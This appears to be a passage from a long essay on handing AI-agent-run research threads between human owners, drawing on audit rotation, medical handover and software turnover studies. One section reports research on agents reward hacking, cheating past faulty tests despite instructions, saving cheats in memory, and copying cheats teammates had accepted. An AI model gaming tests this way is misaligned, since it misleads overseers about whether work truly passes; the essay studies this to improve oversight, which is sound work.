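Critics of such rules object that a named person who lacks time, information or authority can't prevent anything, and serves mainly as someone to blame afterwards. Noon reviews AI governance for company boards, and one of the faults he sees most often is a version of this problem, in which a review takes place on schedule at the end of another meeting but produces no real discussion. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which people produce instructions, logs and inspection records without influencing what the agents do. They point out that a million written justifications from an agent are no use if no human can read them.

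Rotation makes this problem worse for a while after every handover, because the new owner has authority over the thread before understanding it. If the thread changed hands four times a year and each new owner needed three weeks to learn it, its owner would still be learning for 12 weeks out of 52.

A permanent owner with only an hour a week to read nine agents' work remains poorly informed about it all year. Colleagues may not notice, because they assume someone who has owned a thread for so long knows the work well.

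Baum and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to treat the overseer's time and attention as non-negotiable, and should put off using agents for high-risk work if nobody can oversee them properly. In a handover, this would let Carla pause the agents while she catches up, or refuse the thread until Ana has answered her questions. Ana could stay responsible for inherited results during those first weeks, with time set aside to explain them, while Carla takes responsibility for every new decision. If the laboratory can't spare Ana's time or pause the agents, it shares responsibility for whatever Carla then misses.

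## Whether a new owner sees what the last one missed

In the example of the copied test questions, Carla found the error because she ordered new questions, which neither Ana nor Ben had done. The fresh-eyes effect is a new owner's chance of seeing an error or option that the previous one missed. Its value depends on how often an owner notices a flaw and whether the next owner tends to miss the same flaws.

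### How many flaws survive

Suppose each owner has a 40% chance of seeing any given flaw in a thread. If the owners' chances are independent, so that Ben is no more likely to miss a flaw because Ana missed it, then:

chance that a flaw survives n owners = 0.6ⁿ

That is 60% after one owner, 36% after two and 21.6% after three.

Now suppose that 30% of flaws are shared blind spots, which every owner misses for the same reason. Only the other 70% become rarer with each new owner:

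chance that a flaw survives n owners = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6ⁿ

The figures become 72%, 55.2% and 45.1%. However many owners take a turn, the result never falls below 30%.

A permanent owner also keeps looking for flaws, but is probably less likely to see them after getting used to the thread. In the last row of the table, an owner who stays has an assumed 40% chance of seeing an ordinary flaw in the first term and a 10% chance in each later term.

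| Flaws left out of 100 | After one term | After two terms | After three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New owner each term, no shared blind spots | 60 | 36 | 21.6 |
| New owner each term, 30 shared blind spots | 72 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| Same owner throughout, 30 shared blind spots | 72 | 67.8 | 64.0 |

With these numbers, three owners find 19 more flaws than one permanent owner. Without blind spots, the difference would be 27. All the percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 10%. If better knowledge of the thread kept the permanent owner's chance at 40% in every term, that owner would find as many flaws as three newcomers.

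The calculation applies to anyone who examines the thread closely, whether or not they own it. A laboratory could therefore get much of the same benefit by rotating only the deputy, provided the deputies examine it as closely as an owner would.

### Why successive owners may miss the same thing

When agents run a thread, a new owner learns about the work largely from what the agents wrote. If the agents describe the test in their summary as "1,000 new questions", Ana, Ben and Carla will all picture a test without near-copies. Each of them then has almost no chance of seeing the flaw, because it isn't in the summary. A handover note can make this worse, since Ben also starts from Ana's idea of which parts are sound.

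He could ask a different AI model to look for errors, but it may not be very independent of the first. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and AI models labelled the same 90 items, deciding among other things whether a scientific question counted as "substantially resolved". Two leading models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of the items. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60, compared with 0.17 between the human readers. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In general, the models agreed with one another far more than with any person.

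The models may have agreed because they were right. The human expert's labels were closer to theirs than the non-expert's were, and the instructions didn't make clear how strict to be. But a laboratory that has one model check another's work shouldn't treat the check as an independent opinion until it has tested how often both models miss the same error.

New owners can take a more independent first look at the work. Before opening Ana's handover note, Carla could read 50 of the test questions and some of the model's answers, and write down anything that seems odd. This takes an hour or two, and she can only do it once, because the note will influence how she sees the test.

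### What happens when audit partners change

Auditing offers the largest body of evidence on fresh eyes. A partner at an accounting firm leads the team that checks a company's accounts. When the partner changes, the firm can keep the rest of the team and its files, much as the agents, logs and code remain when a research thread changes owner. In the United States, partners once had to leave a client after seven years and stay away for two. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 led to a limit of five years, followed by five years away. The aim was both to stop partners from getting too close to their clients and to have someone take a "fresh look".

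Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, studied this in China using data on audit adjustments, which are corrections to a company's draft accounts. Researchers can rarely see these corrections because companies normally publish only the final accounts. The accountancy body ACCA (2018) reports that, in the study, auditors made adjustments in 75% of cases in a new partner's first year, compared with 66% in years that mandatory rotation did not affect.

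They also made adjustments in 77% of cases in the outgoing partner's last year. A new partner's perspective can't explain that increase, because the new partner hadn't started yet. Like the Argentine loan officers, the outgoing partners may have been putting things in order before a successor arrived. So rotation seems to have improved these audits both before and after the partner changed.

Nearly twice as many corrections lowered profits as raised them. The downward corrections cut reported profit by 16.2% on average, while the upward ones raised it by about 9.8%. Companies usually have more reason to exaggerate profits than to hide them, so this pattern is roughly what you would expect if the auditors were catching real errors.

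### A much smaller effect in the United States

*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors. The data cover 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, including 17,903 yearly audits and 2,385 mandatory rotations. The researchers compared audits of the same client at different points in a partner's five-year term, allowing for changes in the client's size, finances and risk. They used ten measures of quality, including audit faults found by inspectors and signs of manipulated profits.

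Nine of the ten measures showed no clear change over a partner's term. The exception was how often companies announced restatements, which are corrections to accounts they have already published. Companies announced a restatement in 5.9% of years on average, and the chance fell by about half a percentage point with each year the partner stayed, or about two points from the first year to the fifth. But the accounts that new partners approved were no less likely to need correcting later.

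Gipper and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the fresh-look argument. Someone choosing between owners for a research thread might give more weight to the one exception among the ten measures, since a new owner is supposed to find errors from before the handover. That result could be due to chance, but an earlier American study, which identified rotations from companies' letters to the stock-market regulator, found the same pattern in restatements. The new partners seem to have been slightly better at finding old errors but no better at avoiding new ones.

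After a rotation, the audit also took about 2.2% more hours in the new partner's first year than in the third, and the client paid 1.4% less. For a median audit of 6,530 hours and $1.35 million, that is about 145 extra hours and $19,000 less in fees. Firms recovered the money later in the term, as fees rose and hours fell.

A smaller American study found even less benefit. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), Kuang, Whited and two colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes forced by the five-year limit. Audits did not improve in the first year or two after a change. The researchers found some evidence that serious errors became more likely, but urged caution because such errors were rare and the sample was small.

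### Why the Chinese and American results differ

A newcomer can find only problems that others have missed. Large American companies already face pressure from investors, inspectors and lawsuits, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that this pressure, together with the five-year limit, may prevent audits from getting much worse under one partner. Zhang told ACCA that personal relationships matter so much in China that a long association between auditor and client may encourage collusion.

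Differences within China support this explanation. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) studied 273 listed companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a rotation. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weaker legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Rotation made no difference where the law was better developed or a few large firms dominated. A laboratory that relies on its owners' word might likewise gain much more from new owners than one whose threads already go through strict outside checks.

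The studies also looked at different stages of the work. The Chinese data show corrections that auditors made before publication, whereas the American measures mostly capture errors that remained afterwards, or signs of possible errors. An American partner could have improved some draft accounts without noticeably changing any of these measures.

Preparation may also matter. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the later published version of their study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found signs that incoming partners "shadow" outgoing ones before taking over. Anecdotally, this can start up to two years ahead. At large clients, the partners as a group worked about 4% more hours in the outgoing partner's last year than in that partner's third, and the new lead partner then needed no extra time. Gipper told CPA Practice Advisor that such efforts to prevent disruption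 probably help explain why the fresh look brought so little.

This is awkward for a laboratory that makes each deputy the next owner. After three months of following Ana's work and hearing her explanations, Ben will be well prepared, but he won't have a very fresh perspective. The laboratory could keep the deputy system for continuity and have somebody from another thread spend a day or two looking for errors just after the handover.

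More complete changes brought more new findings, but also more mistakes. When the lead partner and the reviewing partner changed together, announcements of restatements became even more likely in the first year. When a client switched to a different audit firm, the new auditors reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls more often. They also made mistakes because they didn't know the client, and the regulator found more faults in their audits.

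Gipper and colleagues stress that all these results are associations, because firms choose which partner to assign to each client. They also counted 1,467 partner changes before the five-year limit, and the unexplained ones tended to follow restatements or severe inspection findings. If a laboratory compared threads that had changed owner with threads that hadn't, it could easily blame the new owners for problems that had led it to replace the old ones.

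### Old research groups

An owner can also miss opportunities, because a group that has worked together for years may stop hearing about other people's ideas. In *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, Katz and Allen (1980) described the common belief that engineers in a stable group come to think they have a monopoly on knowledge in their field, and examined 50 research and development project groups.

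*The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* reports that as the membership of project groups became more stable, they communicated less with important sources of information inside and outside their organisations, and their technical performance suffered. Katz published a later version of this research in a journal in 1982. *Project Performance and Group Longevity* links the decline specifically to long-lived groups that isolate themselves from these sources.

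This doesn't by itself support replacing a long-serving owner, because Katz found that communication depended more on the group's average tenure than on each engineer's own. If six people have worked on a project for five years and a newcomer replaces the leader, the average falls only to four years and two months, and the other five still have the same contacts and habits.

An AI-run thread may have only an owner and a deputy, so replacing one of them halves their average tenure. That might open the thread to outside ideas more than replacing one member of a larger group would, though Katz's engineers did their own technical work and an owner supervises agents that do it. If isolation is the problem, the laboratory could also have the owner present the thread to outsiders every month. Stable groups performed poorly only on average, so Katz (1983), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on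 Project Member Responses to Their Work*, asked how any that performed well managed to do so.

### New research teams

Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research*, studied teams that wrote scientific papers. They defined a team's freshness as the share of its members who had not worked with any of the others before. A team of five in which three people have published together and two are new to everyone has a freshness of 0.4. Papers by fresher teams were more original and influenced a wider range of disciplines, especially if the teams were large.

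By this definition, the rota for six researchers produces no fresh teams after the first quarter. In April, the same six pairs of owner and deputy move to different threads, so every thread has a new owner but everyone is working with somebody they already know. To get the kind of team that Zeng and colleagues studied, the laboratory would have to mix the pairs or bring in people from elsewhere.

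New teams may not cause the originality either. A scientist with an unusual idea often needs collaborators from another field, so the idea could be the reason the new team formed. The study also covers only published papers. If new teams more often fall apart before publishing, the study will make them look better than they are.

Other researchers have found advantages in keeping a team together. *Freshness, Persistence and Success* (2025) describes two lines of research. In one, repeated collaboration makes success more likely, especially for teams whose members differ in discipline or experience. In the other, fresh teams do more original work. In *Team formation and team impact* (2022), Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues considered it still unclear whether fresh members improve a team's performance, which they measured by citations.

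Being new to a team also differs from being new to science. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with many beginners tend to write more disruptive papers. A successor who has owned four other threads is not a beginner, so a laboratory can't expect that benefit from rotating its experienced staff. Originality is also different from catching errors, and none of these studies of scientific papers shows that a newcomer would have noticed the copied questions.

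### How much researchers disagree

A second owner can add something only if their judgement sometimes differs from the first owner's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers some evidence that it would. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The study measured how often one person's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in that person's discussion.

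Before the discussions, people's judgements matched 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Afterwards they matched 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not improve agreement. But among judgements that people were strongly confident in after discussion, agreement was 68%. To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimated agreement at 77% on the remaining 92 pairs of proposals.

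The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and the 53% is closer to what a laboratory should expect when one busy researcher takes over from another. Even the 53% may be too low. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Two owners who each studied a thread for weeks might agree more often, or they might have firmer reasons to disagree.

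High agreement would not prove that anybody was right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges working independently each pick it 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Two judges who pick the better proposal only 20% of the time would also agree in 68% of cases. Disagreement is no easier to interpret. If Ana and Ben are equally good judges and prefer different experiments, Ben has a 50% chance of being right, even though he is the current owner.

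Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to identify why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In these cases, a second judge can correct the first, and both can usually see who was mistaken. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. An experiment might settle that, perhaps months later. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, or combined them differently.

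When a new owner changes a thread's direction only because their priorities differ from the last owner's, nobody has found an error. The laboratory might welcome the change after a year of poor results, but it shouldn't count it as a case of the new owner seeing something the last one missed.

AI models aren't yet a good substitute for the second judge. Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.

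### False alarms and discarded work

Newcomers also object to things that are right. Suppose Ben reviews 100 of Ana's decisions, of which five are wrong. He sees 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly objects to 10% of the sound ones:

correct objections = 5 × 0.4 = 2

mistaken objections = 95 × 0.1 = 9.5

Ben is a reasonably good judge, but only about one in six of his objections is correct. If 30 of the decisions had been wrong, he would have made 12 correct objections and seven mistaken ones. Colleagues should therefore expect most of a new owner's objections to fail in a carefully run thread. A new owner's doubts deserve more trust in a badly run thread, but the laboratory may not know which kind it has.

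The audit studies don't report how many of a new partner's questions led nowhere, but some of the extra hours in the first year probably went on them. That lost time was tolerable because an auditor who asks an unnecessary question gets an answer and moves on. A new owner can do more harm by stopping the work.

If Ben checks every objection he has, at half a day each, he spends nearly six days finding two real errors, though agents could do much of that work. If he instead reverses every decision he dislikes, he fixes two errors and undoes nine or ten sound choices. He should at least ask Ana first, since a good part of the disagreements in TASTE come from misreadings and forgotten earlier work, which she can clear up in minutes.

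Each new owner is another chance to drop a sound hypothesis as well as to catch a flaw, so the risk of losing good hypotheses grows with the number of owners. If each new owner has a 10% chance of dropping a sound hypothesis, the chance that it survives three of them is 0.9³, or 73%.

If a new owner abandons a good line of work, hardly anyone will notice, because nobody runs the experiments that would have shown it was good. But the whole laboratory hears about it when a new owner catches an error, so people there will tend to overestimate how much new owners help. To correct for this, the laboratory could pick a few abandoned lines of work at random, let agents continue them on a small budget, and count how many succeed.

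## What is lost when a thread changes hands

A new owner is more likely to drop a sound hypothesis if nobody has explained why the last owner kept it. The new owner needs those reasons and a small selection of the facts in the agents' logs.

### What a new owner needs

The new owner first needs the current state of the thread, including which results stand, which experiments are still running and how much budget is left. They also need a list of open decisions, an account of what failed and why, the known weaknesses of the results, and the warning signs to watch for.

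The reasons for failures are especially easy to lose. In Anthropic's experiment, Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed because the models were small, and that they might work on larger ones. If a handover note records only that reinforcement learning failed, a successor who moves the thread to a larger model may never try it.

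Some of what an owner knows is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't put all of it into words. After reading hundreds of the agents' reports, Ana may sense that a result is too good long before she can say what is wrong with it. Soft information, such as her opinion that a test is sound, is different because she can easily write it down. She will also leave out things she could have written, because they now seem obvious to her. A successor can bring those out by asking questions, but passing on tacit knowledge probably requires working together for some time.

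### How doctors hand over patients

Medicine has the best measurements of what handovers lose. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a hand-off as a transfer of both information about a patient and accountability for that patient, much like the handover of a research thread. I-PASS is a procedure that Amy Starmer and her team developed in 2011, and its name comes from its five steps. Suppose a doctor is going home and leaves a six-year-old with pneumonia in the care of a colleague on the night shift:

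- Illness severity: the doctor begins with how sick the child is, so the colleague knows which patients to worry about first.
- Patient summary: the doctor explains why the child came in, what has happened since and what the plan is.
- Action list: the colleague has to check a blood test at 10 p.m.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: the child may get worse overnight, and if she needs more oxygen, the colleague should order an X-ray and call the senior doctor.
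- Synthesis by receiver: the colleague repeats the main points and asks questions, and the doctor corrects any mistakes.

Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine North American hospitals in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the procedure, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched patients' records for possible errors five days a week. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

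| Incidents per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The small changes in unpreventable harm and in medication errors, the largest category, were not statistically significant. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, although written and spoken handovers improved at all nine.

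The study had no comparison hospitals without I-PASS over the same months, so something else could have reduced errors. But general improvements in care, or a change in the mix of patients, might well have affected unpreventable harm too, and that barely changed. The nurses knew which period they were in, and the two doctors' blind classification only partly corrects for this.

The handovers took hardly any longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before. But doctors also attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour practice session, and senior staff watched them and gave feedback. Because the hospitals introduced all of this together, the study cannot show how much the five steps would achieve without the training. A laboratory that only emailed its researchers a template might benefit much less.

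Results elsewhere are less impressive. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports that 70% of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved, but rates of infection, readmission and other complications did not change significantly. Such complications have many causes besides poor handovers, so their rates may not reflect better handovers. *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies, found that nearly 93% of them compared the same kind of ward before and after a change, and rated most of the evidence as weak. In more than a quarter of the studies, the only change was a new document.

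### When doctors change rotation

A doctor who hands over patients for the night usually comes back to them after a few hours. Doctors in training also move to a different ward every few weeks, which is closer to a change of thread owner because they leave their patients for good.

Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, studied 230,701 hospital stays at ten American veterans' hospitals. They compared patients whose doctors changed at the end of a rotation, and who then died or went home within a week, with all other patients. Deaths in hospital were more common when an intern (a first-year doctor) changed, whether or not a more senior resident changed too, but not significantly more common when only the resident changed. Deaths within 30 and 90 days were more common after every kind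 of change.

This doesn't show that the changeovers caused any deaths, because patients who stay longer are more likely to experience one. If doctors change every 28 days, a patient who stays two days has about a 7% chance of a changeover, and one who stays 14 days has a 50% chance. Patients who stay for two weeks are also usually sicker, so more of them would die even if their doctor didn't change. Denson and colleagues adjusted for length of stay and other illnesses, but such adjustments rarely remove all of the bias.

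They therefore ran a second analysis, comparing patients who arrived in the two days before a changeover with patients who arrived on the same two days two weeks later. These groups should be much more alike, and their death rates did not differ significantly. But this analysis left out most of the patients, so it could have missed a small effect.

*Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* (Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to 95,282 patients at four Toronto hospitals, where residents normally changed on the first Monday of the month. It compared patients whose first Monday in hospital was a changeover day with patients whose first Monday was an ordinary one. Within a week, 2.4% of the first group and 2.5% of the second had died, and transfers to critical care were equally common in both.

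Patients did stay about 0.2 days longer after a changeover, which Manzoor and colleagues estimate added between 327 and 504 bed-days a year across the four hospitals. Doctors sent home 10.9% of patients on changeover days, compared with 11.6% on ordinary Mondays, possibly because they hesitated to discharge somebody they had just met. A new thread owner may put off a decision to scale up an experiment for the same reason.

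From 2013, these hospitals also moved the changeover of their senior doctors from Monday to Wednesday or Thursday, so that new residents would begin with a supervisor who knew the patients. This made no significant difference, but it was a weak test of staggered handovers because the senior doctors stayed only two or three days longer. In the rota for six researchers, a laboratory could change a thread's owner in April and its deputy in May, leaving a month of overlap.

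Studies of other medical handovers disagree. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* reports no significant link between handovers and deaths among 21,136 emergency patients in Québec City, about half of whom had changed doctors. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, which pools earlier studies, reports a 49% higher risk of dying in hospital when one anaesthetist takes over from another during an operation. The pooled results varied widely, and long operations are riskier and more likely to include a handover, so the true effect could be much smaller.

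The evidence that better handovers prevent errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that changes of doctor cause deaths. Hospitals also have some protection that a research thread may lack. Nurses and other colleagues stay on the ward, and a patient who gets worse usually shows it. A new owner who misunderstands a thread on the first day could misdirect its agents for months.

### What software teams lose

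When developers leave, their code often stays behind without the reasons for its design. *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (Nassif and Robillard) describes how this makes old code a burden for successors, who have to work out the design decisions for themselves.

Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, tried to measure the knowledge lost when developers left Google's Chrome browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. Every quarter, they recorded which developers had written the lines in each file, and counted a file as abandoned when at least 90% of those developers had left. The Avaya project lost 130 files in the median quarter and 209 on average. In the worst 5% of quarters, it lost at least 642 files, and 797 on average.

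A few bad quarters caused much of the loss, presumably because important developers left, or several left together. Scheduled handovers would spread the loss over many smaller events that people could prepare for. But a laboratory would have one of these smaller losses every few months, even if nobody was about to leave.

These counts may also be a poor guide to what people know. The reviewer in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021) has doubts about using file changes to measure knowledge, but has no better measure. Robillard instead interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies for *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, and argues that teams have to adapt the usual remedies to their own circumstances.

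The condition of the work also affects how hard it is to take over. Borg and colleagues found that "marginal owners", developers with a tiny share of a file, were slow to make both small and large changes to bad code. Changes of 20 lines or more took them 93% longer in the worst code than in code of middling quality. There was no significant difference for medium-sized changes.

Borg and colleagues found that bad code slowed new features more than bug fixes. They had expected the opposite, because nobody plans for bugs. Perhaps managers give newcomers the easy bugs. If so, a new thread owner would struggle more with choosing the next experiment than with repairing a broken one.

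These results compare marginal owners in bad code with marginal owners in better code, so they don't show that a newcomer is slower than an experienced owner in the same bad code. Resolution times also varied significantly with code quality for developers who had made over 90% of the changes to a file. The researchers did not examine that result further, and they make no causal claims. Still, it seems sensible to have agents remove dead scripts and label datasets before a handover, since this takes little effort and a newcomer can't easily tell which of six similar files is current.

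### What the agents carry over

In an AI-run thread, the agents that wrote the code can stay when the owner leaves. Ben, the new owner, can ask them in May why they dropped a dataset in February and get an answer within a minute. He should also ask for the log entry, because an agent that finds no recorded reason may offer a plausible guess.

Facts are harder to find when you don't know they exist. Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to look up one another's findings. In two, the agents queried a remote database. The third, which worked best, copied all the findings into each agent's workspace, where the agent could browse them and find things it would not have known to search for. Ben likewise won't search for 150 missing test questions unless he already suspects that some are missing, so he would do better to ask the agents for every change to the test since the thread began.

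The agents may also keep their mistakes. If a single run with a bug in it led them to write in their shared notes that a method fails, later agents and Ben may treat that as settled. Bad habits can persist too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one agent saved a way of cheating in its memory for future runs.

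*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how such habits spread and how long they last. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructions not to cheat. They could report the fault or submit honest code that failed. In one experiment, they could also see their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

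Vaid then gave agents a second problem, with no earlier work to look at. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The cheating rate was then 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not, so most of the difference disappeared.

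This suggests a laboratory could restart its agents when the owner changes and give the new ones only written notes. The new agents would also lack any useful context the old ones had, but the laboratory would learn how much of the thread is written down. If the new agents can't continue from the notes, Ben probably can't either.

Restarting the agents won't help much if the new ones can still find the cheat in the shared record. Marking it as a cheat helps only partly. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway.

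The timing of a warning also matters. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. A successor who finds a cheat that the previous owner approved two months ago faces the second situation. Ben could move the cheat to an archive that only people can read. Vaid did not test whether removing a cheat from the record stops it from spreading, but recommends testing this.

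No human owner changed in these experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Cheating also did not always carry over. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody had labelled the cheats as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem. A laboratory would have to test its own agents to find out how much they carry from one task to the next.

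### One handover, step by step

Suppose Ana had owned the thread in Anthropic's experiment and handed it to Ben, with a one-page note, after the disappointing test on Claude Sonnet 4. The note follows the order of I-PASS and adds rows for failed attempts and weaknesses.

| Part of the note | What Ana writes |
|---|---|
| How much care it needs | A lot. The best score is 0.97, but nobody should build on it yet. |
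| Summary | Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. The best method scored 0.97 on chat preferences, 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. We tried a top method on Claude Sonnet 4 and saw no clear gain. |
| Open decisions | Whether to repeat the Sonnet 4 test with a better way of eliciting the model's preferences. Decide by 15 April. |
| Failed attempts | Reinforcement learning failed on small models, and we haven't tried it on large ones. The runner-up made coding worse because it relies on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are poor on code. |
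| Known weaknesses | Agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so some scores may come from lucky random seeds. The mathematics and coding data contain shortcuts. |
| What to watch for | If a score jumps overnight, pause the agents and look for submissions that differ by a single answer. |

The note takes her half a day. Ben then spends a week on the thread while she still owns it. On Monday he looks at some of the agents' code and results before reading the note, so that his first impressions are independent of hers. After reading it, he sends her his questions. On Tuesday he has fresh agents rerun the best method from the written instructions.

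On Wednesday, Ana and Ben each read the same ten reports from the agents and separately mark which they would trust. They disagree about three. When Ana tries to explain why one of them bothers her, she realises that the agents report an average over several runs unless one run did unusually well. She had been reacting to this for weeks without noticing, so it wasn't in her note. On Thursday, Ben answers the agents' requests while Ana watches and steps in only if he is about to make a serious mistake.

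On Friday, Ben explains the thread back to Ana. He says the best method works on small models but failed on a large one, so he plans to have the agents look for a new method. Ana tells him that the team tried a different method on Sonnet 4, one that scored 0.78, and that it may have failed because of how the team elicited the model's preferences. Nobody has tried the best method, which scored 0.97, on a large model.

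Ana's note was accurate and Ben had read it carefully, but "a top method" was clear only to someone who already knew which method she meant. She would not have discovered the misunderstanding if he had just told her he had no more questions. They corrected the note, and Ben took over that afternoon.

The handover took Ben five days and Ana about two, including the time she spent answering his questions. The rota for six researchers had allowed for this. No study has tested this procedure on a research thread. Based on the I-PASS results, the note and the restatement look worthwhile, though they may not be without the training. Ana can correct Ben only where she understood the agents' work herself.

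## How well owners understand work that agents did

Ana could correct Ben because she had read hundreds of the agents' reports. Someone who had owned the thread just as long but read only the weekly summaries might have missed the same misunderstanding.

The case for long terms depends on people understanding a thread better the longer they own it. That is a reasonable assumption for researchers who write their own code and run their own experiments, since they learn by doing the work. When agents do the work, an owner's second six months may add very little to their understanding. Rotation wouldn't solve this and could make it worse. If owners learn slowly and a thread has four of them in a year, each may leave knowing little more than what was in the summaries.

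No published study seems to have followed the owners of agent-run research long enough to establish how well they understand the agents' work. The closest evidence comes from staff at one AI company describing their work, and from experiments in which programmers used AI for an hour or two.

### What Anthropic's staff said

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check.

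Most people saved time, but some spent much longer on tasks when Claude helped. They said they had to clean up its code and work harder to understand it because they hadn't written it.

Several also missed learning by accident. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and gradually builds up a picture of the whole system. Long-serving owners of ordinary projects get much of their knowledge this way. One interviewee said such learning happens much less now that Claude can go straight to the problem.

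Some staff worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", that people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. Some engineers occasionally did a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they knew Claude could do it. Others weren't worried. One expected to recover any lost skills if needed, and another said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning.

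Claude also changed whom people asked for help. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer said junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, but got better answers and learned faster. A deputy who asks the agents everything may likewise learn the facts of a thread quickly, but the owner will no longer hear what confuses the deputy.

These are the opinions of volunteers who work for the company that makes Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. Staff can probably delegate much more today, but they don't necessarily understand more of the result, because better agents give their owners fewer occasions to learn about the work. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in the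 average session, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

### A trial of learning with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chatbot that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

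The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

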